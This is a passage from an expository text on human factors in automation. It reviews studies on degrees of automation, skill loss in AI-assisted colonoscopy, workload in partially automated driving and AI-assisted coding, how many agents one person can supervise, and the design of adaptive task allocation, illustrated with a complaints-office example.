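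Pilots responded to the lights and gauges faster with partial automation (3.28 seconds on average) than with full automation (3.81 seconds). Hancock reports that they followed the path most accurately with full automation and least accurately when they did everything by hand. However, the average tracking error he prints is lower for manual trials (1.19) than for automated ones (1.37), which contradicts this. The pilots' workload ratings didn't differ between conditions.

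The results only weakly support Hancock's conclusion that the final decision should be left to the pilot. The half-second difference may come from the counting, which pilots had to do only under full automation. He had no pilot targeting performance to compare under full automation, and in the other conditions the pilots were already close to perfect. The computer also never broke down and left the targeting to a pilot who had been watching it. It did choose the wrong weapon for the last target in each automated trial, and under full automation the pilots failed to report this only once. But they had been told to look out for mistakes, and the trials lasted only six minutes.

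The experiment suggests that a person can keep the decision with little added burden. The pilots who released the weapons themselves handled the targets well and reported no extra workload. The pilot will also have to answer for the result of firing, which is a reason apart from reaction times to leave that decision to a person.

### The dispute over realistic work

Most experiments in the meta-analysis had students use simplified simulations. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, looked for the same pattern among licensed nuclear operators in a simulator of the whole plant.

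The crews used a computerised procedure system to test the valves that relieve excess pressure. They worked with four degrees of automation, starting with a manual procedure. During the test one valve stuck open, and the crew had to notice this and close another valve to block the leak. The stuck valve caused trouble again when the plant developed a second fault and when the reactor shut down automatically.

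Jamieson and Skraaning found that situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, but they found no effect on workload or on how well the crews handled the failure. The lumberjack model predicts that the crews with the most automation would have the poorest situation awareness and handle the failure worst.

In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, Jamieson and Skraaning describe further evidence from an earlier experiment at the French electricity company EDF, in which automated procedures made routine work more efficient without worsening performance when something failed. They also re-examined a 2009 study in which automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power, and operators helped when systems failed. They searched performance data, video and interviews for moments when a crew had lost track of what was happening. They found 17 probable cases and had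 experts examine them, but concluded that the expected decline in performance was absent.

Wickens and colleagues raised five objections to the main experiment. The most fundamental is that it tested a failure in the plant, a stuck valve, while the lumberjack model is about failures of the automation. The procedure system that was helping the crew kept working and gave no bad advice, and such help might well make a stuck valve easier to deal with.

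This objection is fair but somewhat overstated. With the valve stuck open, the conditions for the next step were not met, so the automated procedure couldn't continue and the crew had to work out what to do. The nearest equivalent in the complaints office would be an AI that halts because the courier's tracking site is down, leaving the handler to take over. The experiment provides much less evidence about an AI that carries on and pays refunds under a rule it has misinterpreted.

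The objection to the measure of situation awareness is stronger. At the end of each scenario, the operators rated how important various plant readings had been, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of experts. An operator can know that the state of a valve matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Knowing which readings matter could come from general training, and it isn't obviously what a crew needs in the minute after something goes wrong. So the surprising result that more automation improved situation awareness may not mean that operators knew more about the current state of the plant.

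Wickens and colleagues also thought that eight crews might be too few to reveal a difference. In response, Jamieson and Skraaning added data from two more scenarios in the same series of experiments and again found no significant effect on response time (p = 0.78) or task performance (p = 0.70). A large effect in this kind of work therefore seems unlikely, though there could still be a small one.

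The operators themselves reported more trouble staying in the loop, and worse cooperation with the automation, as its degree increased. Wickens and colleagues think these ratings deserved more weight because they came from professionals and fit the lumberjack model. Jamieson and Skraaning trust the performance measures more, and the operators may simply have disliked an unfamiliar system. But people who feel they are losing track are sometimes right before it shows in their results, so the ratings are a good reason to run longer studies.

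The remaining objection is that the experiment didn't measure routine performance, so it could test only whether more automation makes recovery from failure worse. The EDF experiment measured both routine performance and recovery, but its participants were mostly engineers who worked alone and didn't have to use the automated procedures.

In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning responded to all five points and kept their conclusion that designers of complex systems lack evidence for applying the lumberjack model to them. That seems right, since a control room has trained crews who check each other's work. But their experiments don't show that professionals are safe from the effect when the automation breaks or misleads them. Wickens and colleagues point out that aviation accident reports often mention the same problems, which shows that experienced people can have them.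 These reports can't, however, show that less automation would have prevented the accidents, or how many accidents automation prevented.

The sensible course for a designer is to test the particular system with the people who will use it, rather than pick a side in this debate. The test should deliberately make the AI fail, both by stopping and by giving plausible wrong answers.

### When more automation pays

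Even if more automation does make failures worse, it can still be the right choice when failures are rare. Suppose it saves s minutes on each case and adds c minutes to the cost of each failure, and a share p of cases end in failure. The average gain per case is then

gain = s − p × c

which is positive when p is less than s / c.

Suppose that letting the AI choose and pay refunds saves a shop's complaints handler 2 minutes per case, but that each failure takes 300 minutes longer to sort out than it would have if the handler had been doing the work by hand. The change saves time overall only if fewer than 1 in 150 cases fail. Over 3,000 complaints, it saves 6,000 minutes before counting failures. If 1 case in 300 fails, the ten failures add 3,000 minutes of work, and the shop still saves 3,000 minutes. If 1 in 100 fails, the thirty failures add 9,000 minutes, and the shop spends 3,000 minutes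 more than it would have without the change.

The rule becomes more useful with a third option. Suppose the AI finds the order and summarises it but the handler still chooses the refund. This saves only 1.5 minutes per case, but because the handler has kept up with the decisions, a failure adds only 60 minutes. The average gains over working by hand, in minutes per case, are:

| Failure rate | AI also chooses and pays the refund | Handler chooses the refund |
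|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −1.0 | 0.9 |
| 1 in 300 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.7 | 1.4 |

At a failure rate of 1 in 300, automating the refund decision works better than doing everything by hand, but partial automation that leaves the decision to a person works better still. Automating the decision as well is the best option only when failures are rarer than 1 in 480. A manager who compares full automation only with the old manual process could easily overlook the partial option.

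These figures are invented, and real ones are hard to get. A shop would need to handle about 450 refunds in a row without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 150, assuming that failures are independent and nothing about the work changes. But new products and new versions of the AI keep changing the work.

The two quantities in the rule also affect each other. People tend to stop checking a machine that almost never fails, so they may notice a failure later and take longer to fix it. Making the AI twice as reliable therefore won't necessarily halve the time lost to its failures. An average in minutes is a much better measure for late parcels than for a reactor or surgery, where a single failure may be too serious for any amount of saved time to make up for.

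The extra time a failure takes can also grow over the years. If the handler gets so out of practice that each failure adds 600 minutes instead of 300, the break-even point in the first example moves from 1 in 150 to 1 in 300, even though the AI is as good as before. So the calculation depends on whether people who use AI regularly get worse at working without it.

### Do doctors lose skill when they use AI?

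The most discussed evidence on this comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. One aim is to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can analyze the video and mark suspicious spots, while the doctor decides how to respond. The standard measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

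*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI before and after four Polish centres started using it. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Once the centres had AI, the date of an examination determined whether the doctor used it, so the same doctors still did some examinations without it. Zhou (2025) reports in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the change to 22.4% of 648 in the three months after. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

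If AI caused this, it is evidence against the idea that automation is fairly safe as long as it only supplies information and leaves decisions to people. The software only pointed out possible adenomas, and the doctors still made every decision about treatment. But it did take over part of the work of looking, so perhaps people lose whichever skill they stop using, and doctors who need to be able to find adenomas without AI have to keep practicing without it.

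There are several reasons to doubt that AI was the cause. The study compared two periods and included no centres that carried on as before, so anything else that changed that winter could have contributed. Zhou notes that Budzyń and colleagues did not report how long the doctors took to withdraw the camera. Doctors do much of their looking during withdrawal, so its length could significantly affect the detection rate. The patients also differed between the periods, though not always in ways that would explain the fall. The later group had more men, who were more likely to have an adenoma found in this study, and that should have raised the rate. After adjusting for differences like these, the researchers still found lower odds of detection after the introduction of AI (an odds ratio of 0.69).

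Hospital + Healthcare's *Does routine AI assistance erode endoscopy skills?* gives the doctors' detection rate with the AI switched on as 25.3%, below the 28.4% they had achieved before they had any AI. Either the software helped these doctors too little to make up for their own decline, or adenomas were harder to find in the second period for some other reason. If adenomas were harder to find, part of the fall in unaided detection has nothing to do with skill.

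The decline also may not be a loss of skill, since it happened over three months in doctors with an average of 28 years' experience. They may have got used to waiting for the software to point something out. In an experiment Zhou mentions, people watching colonoscopy videos moved their eyes over a shorter distance when the software was on. A habit like that could carry over to examinations without AI, and it might be much easier to correct than a loss of ability.

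Later work has not repeated the Polish result. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it and after it was removed. The seven inexperienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more in 31.9% of examinations before AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% after its removal. After adjustment, the first and last phases did not differ significantly. The AI therefore helped these doctors while they had it, but did not make them clearly better or worse afterwards. This result is a poor guide to how AI affects specialists, who have more skill to lose.

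Other doctors are more optimistic. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial, presents a study by Okumura and colleagues as reassuring. That study ran for three years at a single centre with the software in half of its examination rooms, so doctors had plenty of time to learn from it and also kept working without it. A review, *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, calls the findings on loss of skill inconsistent, which is fair, given that the handful of studies differ in their doctors, measures and lengths of exposure.

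The benefits of using the software are better documented, though they vary. Zhou cites a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with the software and 36.7% without it. A three-month trial at her own hospital found no significant difference, and her unit stopped using the software. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some trials may overstate the benefit. If the doctors in a trial were already used to the AI, their unaided results may have been worse than before they started using it, which would make the AI's benefit look larger. Zhou thinks this is hard to support without examining each trial's design.

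Anyone deciding how much to delegate to AI has reason to measure the possible loss of skill, even though nobody has established how large it is. The Polish centres could detect a decline only because their doctors still did some examinations without AI. A workplace that uses AI for every case would have no comparable figure, and might not learn how well its staff work alone until the system fails.

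## What partial automation does to mental workload

Giving an AI an hour's work doesn't necessarily reduce a complaints handler's workload by an hour. Onnasch and colleagues pooled experiments and found no reliable drop in workload as automation increased. One reason is that delegating a task creates other work, which the person who delegates usually has to do.

### The work that delegation adds

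The person gives up the effort of doing the task and takes on some or all of the following:

- Instructing, which means explaining what they want, including things they would never have to put into words if they did the task themselves.
- Monitoring the machine while it works, in case it needs help or goes wrong.
- Checking the finished result.
- Switching, which means putting down other work, remembering how the delegated task stood, and finding their place again afterwards.
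- Taking over when the machine fails, and finishing or redoing the task.

Delegation saves work only if these add up to less than the work it removes. Here is the sum for two tasks in the complaints office, with invented figures in minutes:

| | Weekly report | Twenty live chats with customers |
|---|---|---|
| Doing it by hand | 90 | 120 |
| Instructing | 5 | 5 |
| Monitoring | 0 | 70 |
| Checking | 15 | 10 |
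| Switching | 2 | 10 |
| Taking over | 9 | 30 |
| Total with the AI | 31 | 125 |

The report is a good task to hand over because nobody has to watch the AI write it, and the handler can check the totals whenever they have 15 minutes. One report in ten is useless and takes 90 minutes to redo, which adds an average of 9 minutes a week.

The chats are a poor case for partial automation. Customers see each of the AI's replies immediately, so the handler reads along, which takes three and a half minutes per chat. The handler also takes over five of the twenty chats. Each of these takes two minutes to catch up on, because the handler is following several chats at a time, and another six to deal with the customer. In total, the work takes five minutes longer than if the handler had answered every customer without the AI. Not reading along would save just over an hour, but the shop would then learn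 about the AI's bad promises from its customers.

Time is only a rough measure of mental workload. An hour of watching for a wrong promise may be more tiring than an hour of typing, and the handler has to pay attention whenever a customer writes. If their manager fills the hour saved on the report with more complaints, the shop gets more done but the handler is as busy as before.

Delegation can still reduce workload. In *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (2026), participants guided a group of robots either by remote control or through a shepherding interface, in which they gave broader commands to a robot helper. On 21-point NASA-TLX scales, they rated their workload at 9.66 on average with the shepherding interface and 11.87 with remote control. With the shepherding interface, they still had to watch the shape of the group and decide when to change commands, but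 they did not have to control every movement.

### Partially automated driving

Some cars can steer and control their own speed, but the driver must keep watching the road and be ready to take control at any moment. The car industry calls this level 2. The driver gives up most of the physical work and supervises the car instead.

*Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) pooled 41 studies, with 1,482 participants, that compared partially automated driving with manual driving. Nineteen of the studies took place on real roads and the rest in simulators. To combine different measures, the paper used the standardised mean change, the difference between the two kinds of driving in units of standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is a small change, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. A negative value here means that the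 measured quantity was higher with the automation on.

| Outcome | Independent samples | Standardised mean change | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental workload | 26 | 0.039 | −0.076 to 0.154 |
| Looking away from the road | 17 | −0.513 | −0.733 to −0.294 |
| Other activities, such as using a phone | 10 | −0.281 | −0.513 to −0.050 |

On average, automated steering did not measurably reduce drivers' mental workload. The confidence interval is narrow enough that even a small average effect is unlikely.

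The results depended somewhat on how researchers measured workload. Tests of reaction time suggested slightly more workload with automation (−0.132). Drivers' ratings suggested less, though not significantly (0.226), and physiological measures such as heart rate showed no clear difference. The ratings also varied more between studies than chance would explain. In the five studies that gave drivers a second task both with and without automation, they rated driving by hand as clearly more demanding (0.578). In the twelve without a second task, they rated the two about the same (0.059). Automation may therefore feel like a relief mainly to people who have another task to do.

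The finding that drivers look away more is better supported. It held on real roads as well as in simulators, and Vasta and Biondi found no sign of publication bias, the tendency of journals to favor significant results. They did find signs of publication bias in the results for workload and for other activities. The average effect for other activities also came almost entirely from three simulator samples (−0.756), so that result is weaker than it looks. On real roads, where drivers can crash, the change was small and not significant (−0.109).

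Only one of the studies, by Cooper and colleagues, let drivers decide when to turn the automation on. Vasta and Biondi think it suggests that some of the workload comes from having to use automation when drivers wouldn't choose to. That would support selective delegation, but Vasta and Biondi's table of studies and their discussion conflict on what Cooper and colleagues found.

### Relieving the capacity that is overloaded

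Drivers have more attention to spare for the scenery but no less workload, perhaps because there are several kinds of workload. Wickens proposes that people have partly separate capacities for seeing and hearing, for words and spatial layouts, and for physical action as opposed to perception and thought. This is why most people can steer a car while listening to the news but not while reading it. Automation should help most when it takes over work that draws on a capacity that is nearly used up.

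An experiment with 60 undergraduates tested this idea on a simulated military robot. Each participant had three jobs at once: driving the robot along a set route with a joystick, watching video from its camera for armed enemies, and watching a map for icons that appeared, vanished or moved. The driving was easy, but the other two jobs competed for visual attention. For 31 participants, the computer could play a sound whenever the map changed, without indicating what had changed. For the other 29, it could drive the robot.

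The sounds helped far more with the map. Participants correctly identified 64% of the changes with the sounds on and 44% with them off. Automatic driving raised the figure only from 44% to 48%.

But the sounds didn't make the work feel lighter. Participants who had them reported more time pressure than those with automatic driving (65 against 51 out of 100) and more effort (74 against 62), and their heart rhythms also pointed to a higher workload. The experimenters think the sounds made people aware of changes they would otherwise have missed, so they tried harder. The sounds also didn't help participants spot more enemies in the video, as would be expected if the sounds had freed much visual attention.

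So the experiment supports matching automation to the overloaded capacity to improve results, but much less to reduce strain. It also suggests that workload ratings can make a useful aid look bad, because someone who tries to follow the whole map will have a harder time than someone who gives up on half of it.

Handlers in the complaints office are often limited by how much they can read. After a morning of reading messages, a handler gains little from an AI that writes replies, because the handler has to read those too. An AI that finds the one relevant sentence in a long order history might relieve them more, even if it does far less of the work.

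### How many agents one person can supervise

Researchers who study robots have a simple formula for how many machines one person can supervise at once. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, start from two quantities: how long a robot can work alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level, and how much of the person's time it takes to get the robot going again. The number of robots one person can operate is called the fan-out:

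fan-out = (time alone / time per interaction) + 1

Suppose an AI agent can work alone for 12 minutes and then needs 3 minutes of attention. While it works, the person can attend to four other agents, so the fan-out is 12 / 3 + 1 = 5. If each interaction takes 6 minutes instead, the fan-out is 12 / 6 + 1 = 3.

Giving an agent more autonomy doesn't always raise its fan-out, the number of such agents one person can manage at once. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that accepts its goals as statements in formal logic. It might work alone for a long time, but writing the statements could take so much effort that the operator would be worse off. An office agent that works for 40 minutes after a 20-minute briefing has a fan-out of 3, lower than that of an agent that needs 3 minutes of attention after every 12 minutes of work.

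The formula also leaves the person no time to rest. In the first example, each agent takes up a fifth of the person's time, so five agents take up all of it. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which operators did significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. Under that limit, the person could supervise three of these agents instead of five, or two instead of three if each interaction takes 6 minutes.

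Another problem is that agents don't politely take turns. Two may need help at once, so one has to wait. An agent may also stop with a question that the person doesn't notice for ten minutes. Cummings and Mitchell add this waiting time to the formula:

fan-out = time alone / (time per interaction + waiting time) + 1

If the agents in the first example wait 3 minutes on average before the person gets to them, the fan-out drops from 5 to 3 (12 / 6 + 1), the same as if each interaction took twice as long.

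Cummings and Mitchell used data from a simulation in which each operator supervised four military drones. Adding waiting times to the formula for how many drones one operator can control cut the predicted number by up to 67%, mostly because operators had lost track of what was happening and didn't realise a drone needed them. Even with a highly automated system, in which operators only had to deal with exceptions, the number fell by 36%. So automating more of the work shortens the queue of drones waiting for attention, but the person still has to notice when something is wrong. Cummings and Mitchell offer the revised formula as an upper limit, not an exact prediction.

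The time per interaction also tends to grow with the number of agents. Olsen and Goodrich point out that an operator has to remember each robot's state and abilities, and human memory is limited. Someone who returns to the fifth agent after dealing with four others may need a minute to recall what they asked it to do. *Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (Wickens, Gosakan and colleagues, 2013) describes a model in which each extra vehicle adds less to the mission's total output, until adding another reduces it. The simple formula can't show this decline, so a manager who relies on it could give someone an eighth agent and get less work from eight than from seven.

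Of the things the formula omits, errors are the hardest to account for. Olsen and Goodrich mention a robot that is quickly getting closer to its target but heading into a dead end. Similarly, an AI agent can write a tidy report from last year's figures. It may work for 12 minutes without asking for anything, and all of that work may be wasted. In the formula, the time the agent spends alone should be how long its work stays acceptable, which the person often can't know without checking.

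### Measured load in people who use AI tools

Several experiments in 2026 measured programmers' mental load while they worked with AI, instead of relying only on what they reported afterwards. The results don't all agree.

In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), White, Rose and colleagues had 20 computer science students read six short programs and answer questions about them. For three of the programs, the students could consult an AI chatbot while reading. As a secondary task, they had to press a button whenever they felt a small motor buzz on their arm or shoulder, which happened every three to five seconds. They reacted 11.2% more slowly with AI, a sign of higher workload. Yet their self-reported workload on the NASA-TLX didn't differ significantly, and neither did their scores on the questions (3.22 out of 4 with AI and 3.23 without).

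White and colleagues conclude that the students were working harder without noticing it. They had excluded the moments when students were typing to the chatbot, because typing would have interfered with pressing the button. But students gave a single rating for the reading and the questions together, which might not have shown an extra burden during the reading. Vasta and Biondi note that people can also react slowly when they have too little to do, so slow reactions don't prove overload.

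The students no longer had the AI while answering the questions, but they were still 6.9% slower. White and colleagues attribute this to mental load carrying over from the reading. Some students may instead have learned less about the code and had more left to work out. About a quarter of the students had let the AI's explanations replace reading the code.

Schutz, Choudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *The Vibe Paradox*, had eleven students program for 20 minutes with a chat assistant, whose suggestions they applied themselves, and for another 20 with an agent that edited the files directly. One session was on a project of their own and the other on unfamiliar code. The researchers recorded electrical activity in the students' brains with a headset and used it to calculate an index that rises with demands on working memory. On unfamiliar code, the typical value was about 1.6 times the resting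 level with the agent and 1.3 times with the chat assistant. On the students' own projects, it was 2.6 times with the agent and 2.0 times with the assistant.

The gap was widest while students wrote prompts and tried out the finished app, and much smaller while they read code or the AI's output. The agent thus seems to have added load mainly in instructing and checking, as one would expect from the sum at the start of this section.

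These results are suggestive, but the sample is tiny. Only three students gave usable recordings for the agent on their own project. Different students used the chat assistant on theirs, so part of the gap may come from differences between people. Schutz and colleagues didn't test the results for significance. Since everyone had some AI help, the experiment also can't show whether either tool was more demanding than programming without AI.

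In *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception*, Burelli, Calefato and colleagues (2026) compared programming with and without AI and found signs of lower mental engagement when participants used AI. With AI, a brain index was lower during the first task, and participants blinked more during the second. They report each sign for only one of the two tasks, so the evidence for a general drop is fairly weak.

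These results conflict less than they seem to. An AI that writes code removes a lot of hard work, so the person's total workload may fall even though they have to instruct the AI and check its code. Burelli and colleagues cite an earlier finding that programmers spent 22.4% of their time verifying an AI's suggestions. In the experiment by White and colleagues, the students had to understand a short program whether or not they used the chatbot. The chatbot removed little of that work and gave them a second text to read.

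### Reported strain among workers

The best-known figures on the mental workload of supervising AI tools in ordinary jobs come from Boston Consulting Group's *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”* (2026), a survey of 1,488 US workers at large companies. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, workers whose jobs involved a lot of AI oversight reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload. Of those who used AI, 14% said they had experienced "AI brain fry", with 26% in marketing and 6% in legal departments. Workers felt most productive with three AI tools at once and less productive with more than four.

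These findings are self-reports from one point in time, so the survey can't show that supervising AI caused the strain. Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) quotes one of the researchers as saying that they had seen the problem in people considered very high performers. Such people may have had exhausting jobs before they supervised any agents. The question was also whether respondents had ever had this kind of fatigue, so a single afternoon of it counts the same as a year.

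CHRO Association's *Patterns in AI Use* found that workers who used AI for routine, repetitive tasks reported less burnout but not less mental fatigue. Perhaps those tasks were tedious but took little thought, so handing them to AI made the job more bearable without making it less mentally tiring. If so, an employer who wants to reduce fatigue would need to look at how much workers have to supervise the AI, as well as how much tedious work it removes.

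In cyber security, alerts can far exceed what the available staff can handle. According to figures from the security company Vectra AI, cited by Conklin, Gao and North (2026) in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, teams receive an average of 4,484 alerts a day, can't deal with 67% of them, and say that 83% are false alarms. People in that position learn to ignore alerts, which is similar to the approval fatigue of people who have to approve an agent's actions.

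Conklin and colleagues describe a submarine technician who helps run the combat system while also watching for attacks on a network of nearly a thousand devices. The technician is busiest when the submarine is in shallow water among many other vessels, which is also when an attack would do the most damage. The researchers propose estimating the technician's workload from data the submarine already collects, such as its depth and the number of vessels nearby, and holding back minor alerts when the workload is high. But they haven't measured anyone's workload, and they only hypothesize that these data can predict how well people review alerts. In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026), 24 people sorted security alerts with AI explanations. The experiment measured workload only by NASA-TLX ratings, so it could have missed the kind of extra effort that White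 and colleagues detected with the buzzer.

### Too little to do

Low workload is a problem too, as Fitts and his co-authors warned when they objected to having people merely watch machines. In the robot experiment, participants who no longer had to drive reported less effort, but their heart rhythms and stress ratings showed signs that they had disengaged from the task.

Vasta and Biondi suggest that something similar happens in cars. When automation leaves drivers with too little to do, they may look around or pick up a phone to keep themselves occupied. This makes them feel better but leaves them less ready to take over. At 110 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 60 metres during a two-second glance at a screen.

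Partial automation can take time to slow people's reactions. In one simulator study, drivers with automation reacted about as quickly as those without it over the whole hour, but more slowly after the first 40 minutes. A twenty-minute trial of an AI tool could easily miss a decline like that.

Giving people fewer agents to supervise can leave them with too little to do. Someone who supervises a single agent that works for 12 minutes and then needs 3 minutes of attention is busy only a fifth of the time. If they just watch it work, their attention will probably drift. They could answer a few complaints by hand in the gaps, which would keep them alert and their skills fresh, but they would have to switch tasks every few minutes.

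## When the system changes the division of work

Under adaptive allocation, the system moves tasks between the person and the machine, so a complaints handler doesn't have to arrange for help when they are busiest. But they have to work with a system that acts on a guess about what they need.

### The adaptive loop

An adaptive system goes through five steps again and again. In the complaints office, they might look like this:

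1. Measure. Every minute, the software estimates the handler's load on a scale from 0 to 100, using the length of the queue and the speed of their replies.
2. Compare. It checks the estimate against a threshold.
3. Move a task. If the load is above the threshold, the AI starts answering messages about late parcels.
4. Tell the person. A line on the screen shows that the AI now has the late parcels, and why.
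5. Measure again. The load has changed, partly because of the move, and the software decides whether to keep the new arrangement.

Feigh, Dorneich and Hayes (2012), in *Toward a Characterization of Adaptive Systems*, note that a designer must decide when a change starts, how long it lasts and when it ends. Researchers have concentrated on the start, although autopilots that disengaged unexpectedly have caused accidents. A system can also adapt without reassigning any tasks. During a rush, it could leave all the complaints with the handler but hold back messages from colleagues or show less detail.

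A careless rule for when the AI returns work can make the system switch constantly. Suppose the handler starts with the late parcels, and the AI takes them whenever the load is above 60 and returns them whenever it is below 60. In a second version, the AI takes the parcels when the load is above 70 and returns them only when it is below 40.

| Load reading | Single threshold of 60 | Thresholds of 70 and 40 |
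|---|---|---|
| 58 | Handler keeps the parcels | Handler keeps the parcels |
| 62 | AI takes them | Handler keeps them |
| 59 | Handler gets them back | Handler keeps them |
| 61 | AI takes them again | Handler keeps them |

With a single threshold, the system moves the task three times in four minutes, whereas with separate thresholds it never does. The readings differ by at most four points, which could easily be measurement error. Thermostats also use separate thresholds, to stop a boiler from switching on and off every few seconds.

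The drawback is that the AI starts helping later. If the load climbs from 58 to 66 and then to 74, the AI starts at 66 with the single threshold, but only at 74 with the other version.

The gap between the thresholds also has to be larger than the relief that the move brings. Call the upper threshold H, the lower one L, and the drop in load from handing over the task d. Just after a handover, the load falls to about H − d. If that is below L, the system immediately gives the task back, the load jumps up again, and the cycle repeats even though nothing about the work has changed. To avoid this, the designer needs

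H − L > d

Suppose the system takes over a task when a handler's load rises above 70 and returns it when the load falls below 55. If the task accounts for 20 points of load, a handler at 72 drops to 52, gets the task back, returns to 72 and loses it again. Thresholds of 70 and 40 prevent this cycle for any task worth less than 30 points. They also fit the goal in *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control*, which is to keep a person's workload within a suitable band.

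Switching can be too fast even when it follows a regular schedule. In *Pilot performance and preference for short cycles of automation*, Scallen, Hancock and Duley (1995) switched a tracking task between pilots and a computer every 15, 30 or 60 seconds, while the pilots managed the fuel and monitored other systems by hand. They concluded that very short cycles disrupt people who have several tasks. But when they looked only at the period just after each automated period, the length of the cycle no longer affected tracking. We can't work out from this experiment how long an office should wait between switches, but someone who needs six minutes to answer a complaint should probably at least have time to finish it.

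### Four kinds of trigger

The load estimate in the example could come from several sources, each of which fails differently.

| Trigger | The AI takes the late parcels when... | Main strength | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | The handler starts making more mistakes | Responds to how this person is doing | Acts after the work has suffered |
| Bodily signals | Heart rhythm or brain activity suggests overload | Can act within seconds, before any mistake | Takes a strong coffee for a heavy workload |
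| Events | The queue passes a hundred messages | Simple, and the handler can predict it | Ignores how the handler is coping |
| A model of the operator | The handler reaches the point in the day when people usually tire | Can act early and needs no sensors | Treats everyone as average |

*Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) describes an experiment in which participants supervised an uncrewed aircraft and a ground vehicle, answered messages and watched a map for changes. If they noticed fewer than half of the changes, software took over identifying the aircraft's targets. They then noticed more changes than when they did everything by hand. They also did better than when the software came on at a set point regardless of their performance. Perhaps some people who were coping well worked better without the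 software.

A performance trigger has to be either slow or unreliable. Someone who notices 60% of changes on average has a 17% chance of scoring below half on eight changes and triggering help they don't need. Judging them on forty changes cuts this chance to 7% but takes five times as long. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo estimate the delay at tens of seconds to many minutes, and doubt that such triggers are practical on real missions. Prinzel (2003), in *Team-Centered Perspective for Adaptive Automation Design*, relays a related objection that such a system can only react.

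Bodily signals are faster but hard to interpret. Feigh and colleagues report that researchers must continually retune the methods that estimate mental state from these signals for each person. They cite a model that used physiological measures and task information to predict whether people could be interrupted. Its predictions matched people's own reports 78% of the time.

An overload detector that is right 78% of the time would produce a lot of false alarms. Suppose it is equally accurate whether or not the handler is overloaded, and the handler is overloaded in one minute out of ten. In 1,000 minutes, it would correctly detect 78 of the 100 overloaded minutes and raise a false alarm in 198 of the other 900, so about seven alarms in ten would be false. Requiring two such detectors to agree would reduce this to about four in ten, if their errors were independent, but the system would then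 miss 39% of the overloaded minutes instead of 22%.

Few such systems have reached a trial. Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation*, searched for research from 2014 to 2023 and found 2,555 records, about half of them duplicates. Only 13 articles applied adaptive automation in aviation. Most of the other papers that passed screening were reviews or design proposals, many of which suggested monitoring the operator's state but did not test it.

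Triggers based on events don't require the system to infer a person's mental state. In an experiment that Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo summarise, military air traffic controllers had software that worked out how aircraft should descend. Measurements of their pupils and heart rhythms showed a lower workload when the software came on only in heavy traffic than when it was always available, possibly because constant availability gave controllers one more thing to look at when they didn't need it. But event-based triggers only cover situations that their designers foresaw, and the same trigger may not suit everyone. A queue of a hundred messages may overwhelm a new handler but not an experienced one.

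### Returning a task to the person for a while

Adaptive systems can also give people more to do. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested whether people would monitor automation better after briefly doing its job. Participants in a flight simulator tracked a target and managed fuel while a computer looked after the engines. They also had to notice when the computer failed. The experiment lasted for three sessions of 30 minutes, and the groups differed in what happened halfway through the second:

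- In the model-based group, everyone took over the engine task for 10 minutes and then gave it back to the computer.
- In the performance-based group, people did the same only if they had been monitoring the computer poorly.
- In the control groups, the computer kept the engine task throughout.

All the groups detected few failures during their first 40 minutes with the automation. When the computer took over the engines again after the 10 minutes of manual control, both adaptive groups detected significantly more failures than before.

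The experiment is good evidence that a short period of manual work can improve later monitoring, at least for the rest of a session. It is weaker evidence for adapting to the individual, because the fixed schedule also worked. Since nearly everyone monitored badly at first, the performance rule may have returned the task to most of its group. The experiment also does not show why the manual period helped. Participants may have relearned what a fault looks like, welcomed a change, or taken the handover as a sign that the engines mattered.

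For the complaints office, the experiment suggests a simple precaution. If the AI answers all the complaints about late parcels, it could leave the handler ten of them each quiet afternoon. This would show the handler what the AI's messages ought to contain, and would keep up some of the skill needed if the AI fails. The timing matters, because ten extra complaints during a rush would make things worse.

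### Combining levels with switching

The designer of an adaptive system has to choose how much the machine does when it is on and how long it stays on. Kaber and Endsley (2004), in *The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation on human performance*, varied both. Participants controlled a changing simulation and watched a gauge as a secondary task. The computer helped at a low, intermediate or high level for 20%, 40% or 60% of the time, and participants worked by hand for the rest. Kaber and Endsley compared these combinations with fully manual and fully automated control. Kaber's dissertation, *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance*, seems to cover the same experiment and reports thirty participants.

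The level of automation mostly determined how well people did the main task and how aware they were of the situation. People performed best with low-level automation. Intermediate levels gave them better situation awareness, but this did not lead to better performance or lower workload.

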